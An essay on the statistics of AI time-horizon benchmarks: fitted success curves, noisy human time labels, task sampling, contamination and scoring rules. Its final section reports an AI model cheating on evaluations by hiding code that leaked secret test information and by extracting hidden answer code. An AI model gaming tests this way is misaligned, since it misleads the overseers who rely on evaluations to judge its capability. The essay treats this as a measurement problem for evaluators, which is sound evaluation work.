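The newest scores are well beyond the old suite's range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier figures were 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and two to four hours for GPT-5.

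A hypothetical system with a threshold of 40 hours and the same slope as Opus 4.6 (0.6) illustrates what longer tasks add. Its expected success rate is 54% on a 30-hour task, the longest in Time Horizon 1.1. Because that suite has no tasks beyond the system's threshold, it could not show success falling below one half, let alone how quickly. The expected rate on a 200-hour task is 28%, so adding a group of these tasks would place results on both sides of the threshold.

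Longer tasks also allow a much stricter test than leaving out families of familiar length. An evaluator can fit a curve to an older system's results on the old suite, record its predictions for tasks of 100 hours or more, and then run the system on those tasks. For Opus 4.6, the logistic curve above predicts 20% success at 120 hours and the Weibull curve predicts 12%. Even with too few tasks to choose between the two curves, a success rate of 50% or zero would count heavily against both. An evaluator concerned only with precision would consider these runs wasted, because nobody needs to score the older system again.

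The test depends on accurate task lengths, but nobody will time many people on projects that last for weeks. If the length estimates for the longest tasks are too high, success rates will seem to fall more slowly with task length than they really do.

In one of METR's new open-ended tasks, AI systems had to design evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If the longest tasks in a suite also need the most judgment, a sharp drop in success on them could be due to their length or to the judgment they need. An evaluator can separate the two effects by including short tasks that need judgment and long tasks that a program can score. Without both kinds of task, a suite may show that a curve based on length alone is wrong without showing what should replace it.

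Kinniment and colleagues include a section of robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics with their results. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended that readers interpret time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. These checks matter most for the newest systems, since each has few results at task lengths near its threshold.

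Checks within a task suite cannot show that its threshold applies to other work. With a threshold of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, a system should pass about 83% of three-hour tasks and 76% of six-hour ones. OpenAI's agents passed 46% and 35% of internal research tasks of roughly those lengths. The comparison is rough because the agents may not all have used the strongest model and OpenAI estimated the task times differently. But the implied slopes are similar, at 0.6 and 0.66, while the thresholds differ by a factor of about 18. Two populations of tasks can therefore have similar slopes but very different thresholds, and an evaluator could see this only by testing on both.

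## Errors in difficulty labels, task sampling and scoring

A test of fit can miss wrong human completion times, unrecorded differences between tasks, a suite that happens to favor one system's strengths, and scoring that counts the wrong things as a pass. Adding tasks built and scored in the same way would repeat these errors, even if the tasks covered every length from a second to a month, so an evaluator needs a different kind of observation to find them.

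### Noisy human times

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. If there are no such times, a researcher estimates the length. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each task, and that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

In its March 2026 note, METR measured how noisy these labels are. It compared different people's times on the same task, and researchers' estimates with times measured later. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging four timings halves the error on a logarithmic scale, so the factor of three becomes about 1.7.

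An invented example shows how this noise affects a threshold. A system has a true threshold of four hours and a slope of 1. The suite has 40 tasks with a true length of one hour, 40 of four hours and 20 of 16 hours. In each group, the evaluator labels half the tasks correctly, a quarter at four times their true length and a quarter at one-fourth of it. These labels are about as noisy as METR's estimates.

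| Labelled length | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with this label | 10 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Success rate if the labels were right | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected success rate | 80% | 70% | 54% | 35% | 20% |
| Fitted logistic curve | 82% | 70% | 53% | 36% | 22% |

Half of the tasks labelled 16 hours actually take four hours, and all of the tasks labelled 15 minutes take an hour. The system therefore passes more of the 16-hour tasks and fewer of the 15-minute tasks than it would if the labels were correct. Its success rate changes more slowly with the labelled length than with the true length, so the fitted slope drops from 1 to 0.51. The 50% threshold rises to 5.1 hours, and the 80% threshold falls from one hour to about 20 minutes.

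Yet the fitted curve stays within about two percentage points of the expected results. A general test of fit would need about 15,000 tasks to detect the problem 80% of the time.

Uneven noise in difficulty labels can lead an evaluator to reject a correct curve. If short tasks are labeled with accurate times and long tasks with rough estimates, success will fall steeply among the short tasks and slowly among the long ones. The evaluator may then replace the logistic model with an asymmetric curve, although only the labels were wrong.

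### Adding noise to remove it

Nobody can subtract unknown errors from the labels, but an evaluator can add more errors and see what happens. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR applied it as follows:

1. Estimate how much random error the human times already contain.
2. Add further random error with λ times the existing variance, refit the curve, and repeat this for 200 simulated datasets at each value of λ.
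3. Fit a trend to the ratio of the new threshold to the original one, using the formula e^(gλ), where g is the estimated growth rate.
4. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, where the total error would be zero, by multiplying the original threshold by e^(−g).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% threshold by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% threshold by 9%. This implies that doubling the error variance had raised the 50% threshold by about 57% on average, though individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase. METR says it can't rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

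The correction also brought the thresholds from the different success curves closer together. With one slope for all systems, the threshold fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. With the Weibull curve, it fell by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes. Noisy labels may therefore have caused part of the earlier disagreement, because they flatten a curve only if its slope is free to change.

A weakness of SIMEX is that it extrapolates to a level of noise that nobody has observed. METR also tried a cruder check, capping every task length at eight hours because the longest labels are the most likely to be too long. This cap lowered recent systems' 50% thresholds by 10% to 15%, but some stayed above eight hours. METR takes this as a sign that the long horizons are not produced by a few greatly overestimated tasks.

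### Errors that all the labels share

SIMEX treats the errors as random and independent. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty from such errors widened the intervals around time horizons by 14%. A shared error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Ordinary choices about how to time people can cause shared errors. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR says that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen average times by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But someone who gives up after six hours may still have shown that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

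A shared error that increases with task length can also distort the growth trend. METR's note acknowledges that consistently misestimating the lengths of its longer tasks could affect the apparent acceleration in 2025. It adds that the effect on the long-run doubling time is limited because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks' labels too short compared with the others. The available data could not test this.

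Repeated timings reveal the random errors. To reveal differences between the groups who timed the tasks, the same people would have to attempt both short and long ones. Neither check uses AI runs, but both use paid hours that could have gone into timing new tasks. If building costs are ignored, timing a 12-hour task a second time costs about as much as timing another 12-hour task for the first time, so the evaluator ends up with one fewer run at the threshold.

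Retiming every task isn't worthwhile for precision alone. With a slope of 0.6, a run at the threshold loses only about 7% of its information if one person timed the task, and 12% if a researcher estimated it. Retiming just 20 tasks, however, would measure the spread between people to within about 16%. In a suite of 240 tasks at the threshold, dropping 20 to fund this would widen the interval by about 4%. That seems a good use of the money, since the size of a SIMEX correction depends on the assumed spread. Labels will matter more as suites grow to include longer tasks, and METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, has a separate appendix on difficulty estimation and human timing.

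### Differences that length does not capture

Even perfectly measured human completion times might not be enough to predict whether a system passes a task. Human time is sufficient if, among tasks that take a person equally long, nothing else about a task helps predict whether the system passes. To check this, an evaluator can rate each task on other attributes, such as its subject, its messiness or what someone would pay for a solution. If an attribute predicts passes and failures that human time leaves unexplained, human time is not sufficient, and the suite also has to match the intended real work on that attribute.

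The choice of attribute isn't obvious. According to METR's January note, the price of a job did not correlate with success on SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs. A task's subject makes a large difference. Time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

A task's subject can also be confounded with its length within a suite. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed none of the tasks between two and four hours long. There were only six such tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about teaching the model to hack. On that reading, the model failed because of the subject and might have passed tasks of the same length on other subjects.

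Similarly, OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models. The gap suggests that length alone is not a sufficient measure of difficulty, but some of it could come from one kind of task being longer, because the breakdown does not hold length constant.

The sufficiency check cannot detect the effect of an attribute that hardly varies within a suite, even if that attribute matters a great deal elsewhere. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's account of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores all of them, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake. Naam argues that benchmarks that need mechanical scoring will tend to select such tidy tasks. METR's January note adds that its tasks are self-contained,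 while most projects that take people months require collaboration. Reanalyzing the existing results could not measure how much those missing features would lower success.

Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's whole suite. They point out that where it predicts poorly, either difficulty is hard to predict or an attribute that would predict it better is missing. Measurement models with several abilities could describe such an attribute, but only if the suite's tasks vary in it.

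### Crossing length with messiness

Suppose a system has a slope of 1, and that a messy task is as hard for it as a tidy one four times as long. Its 50% threshold is 16 hours on tidy tasks and four hours on messy ones. Its success rates are then:

| | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 80% | 50% |
| Messy | 50% | 20% |

If the suite's short tasks are messy and its long ones are tidy, the system passes half of each, so length seems to make no difference. If the short tasks are tidy and the long ones messy, which is closer to what Kwa and colleagues found in METR's first suite, the system passes 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. The fitted slope is then 2 instead of 1, and the fitted threshold is eight hours, which is wrong for both tidy and messy tasks.

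A crossed allocation includes all four combinations of length (short or long) and messiness (messy or tidy). The evaluator can then compare messy and tidy tasks of the same length, and short and long tasks of the same messiness. With 21 different tasks in each combination, or 84 in total, a test would detect the effect of messiness about 80% of the time.

The evaluator could instead spend all 240 runs on tidy 16-hour tasks, which are at the threshold for tidy work. If 84 of those runs go to the crossed allocation, they provide as much information about that threshold as 26 runs placed there. The evaluator therefore loses the equivalent of 58 runs at the threshold, which widens the interval by about 15%, but also gets an estimate of the threshold for messy work, which may be the one that matters to users.

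This calculation assumes that messiness lowers performance by the same number of logits at every task length. If the drop were twice as large on 16-hour tasks as on four-hour ones, even a crossed allocation with all 240 tasks would detect the difference slightly less than half the time. Messy tasks may also need human judges, whose time can cost more than the runs.

### When a few tasks move the threshold

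About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. A developer could have trained a system on them, deliberately or by accident, so METR recalculated the time horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR traced almost all of this drop to RE-Bench. On four of its machine-learning optimisation tasks, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its runs. Opus 4.6 passed 86% on one of them and 100% on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks, so METR considers the high scores legitimate and sees the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect results.

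This is easy to reproduce when the slope is shallow. Suppose an evaluator estimates a system's threshold from 30 tasks of 12 hours each, with a known slope of 0.6. If the system passes 15, the estimate is 12 hours. If it passes four more, the estimate rises to about 30 hours. The evaluator could not tell from the fit whether those four passes reflected general ability or skill at one kind of problem.

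METR's bootstrap interval covers some of this uncertainty, but it can only draw on existing task families. METR said in its January note that it mostly builds tasks that current systems can't do but may manage within a year or two, and acknowledged that this could introduce selection bias.

Comparing public with private tasks also detects only the advantage of having seen the public tasks. A developer that trains a model on many cybersecurity contests may also raise the model's score on private contests it has never seen. *How to game the METR plot* describes this strategy and notes that descriptions of the tasks in METR's HCAST collection are public.

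New tasks from people outside the original team would be a better check, especially if they covered kinds of work missing from the suite. Tasks at the threshold would require no extra runs, because each result also counts towards the estimate. The extra work would be in building and timing them.

But the check is weak when the slope is shallow. With a slope of 0.6, a 40% drop in the threshold lowers success on a threshold-length task only from 50% to about 42%. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 670 fresh tasks and as many old ones. With 40 of each, success on the fresh tasks would have to fall to about 21% to be detected as often, which corresponds to a threshold nine times lower. A few dozen fresh tasks can therefore reveal a badly unrepresentative suite, but cannot confirm a threshold to within a factor of two.

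### What counts as a pass

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had seen in any other public model with the same testing setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

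METR calculated the 50% threshold in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The choice of rule can change the estimated threshold several-fold. Suppose a system with a slope of 0.6 attempts 20 tasks of 12 hours each. It passes eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The corresponding thresholds are about 6, 19 and 49 hours. Each rule produces an ordinary table of passes and failures, so a test of fit cannot show which table is right.

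Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system did the work as intended. It may understate what the system can do, because a system that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Underestimating capability is the dangerous error in a safety case, and finding the shortcut may itself take skill that an attacker could use. Counting cheating as success credits the system with work it did not do.

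Discarding the runs is fair only if the system would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left no data on several informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval became enormous, as with the easy-only suite, because few hard tasks remained to limit the threshold.

Transcript review can show how the system reached its answer. It needs no new AI runs, but it takes skilled people's time and may need access that only the developer can give, as when OpenAI let METR see the model's raw reasoning. Reviewers should also read a random sample of apparently honest passes, because automatic detection can miss cheating. If they read 60 and find no problem, they can be 95% confident that less than 5% of such passes involved cheating that they would have recognised.

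The evaluator can then close the loophole and run the task again. In the small example, this takes six more runs, all on 12-hour tasks, to replace the six results that nobody could interpret. A stricter prompt might also reduce cheating, since METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often it happens. But changing the prompt for one system makes its threshold harder to compare with those of earlier systems.

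Broken tasks matter most when estimating a 99% threshold. METR wrote in its January note that an evaluator would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths for this, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If broken tasks kept every system's success rate at or below 98%, every system's estimated 99% threshold would be zero, however capable it was.

To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, METR used OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in capabilities. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Both sources of evidence have faults, but neither depended on how METR scored the cheating in its own suite.
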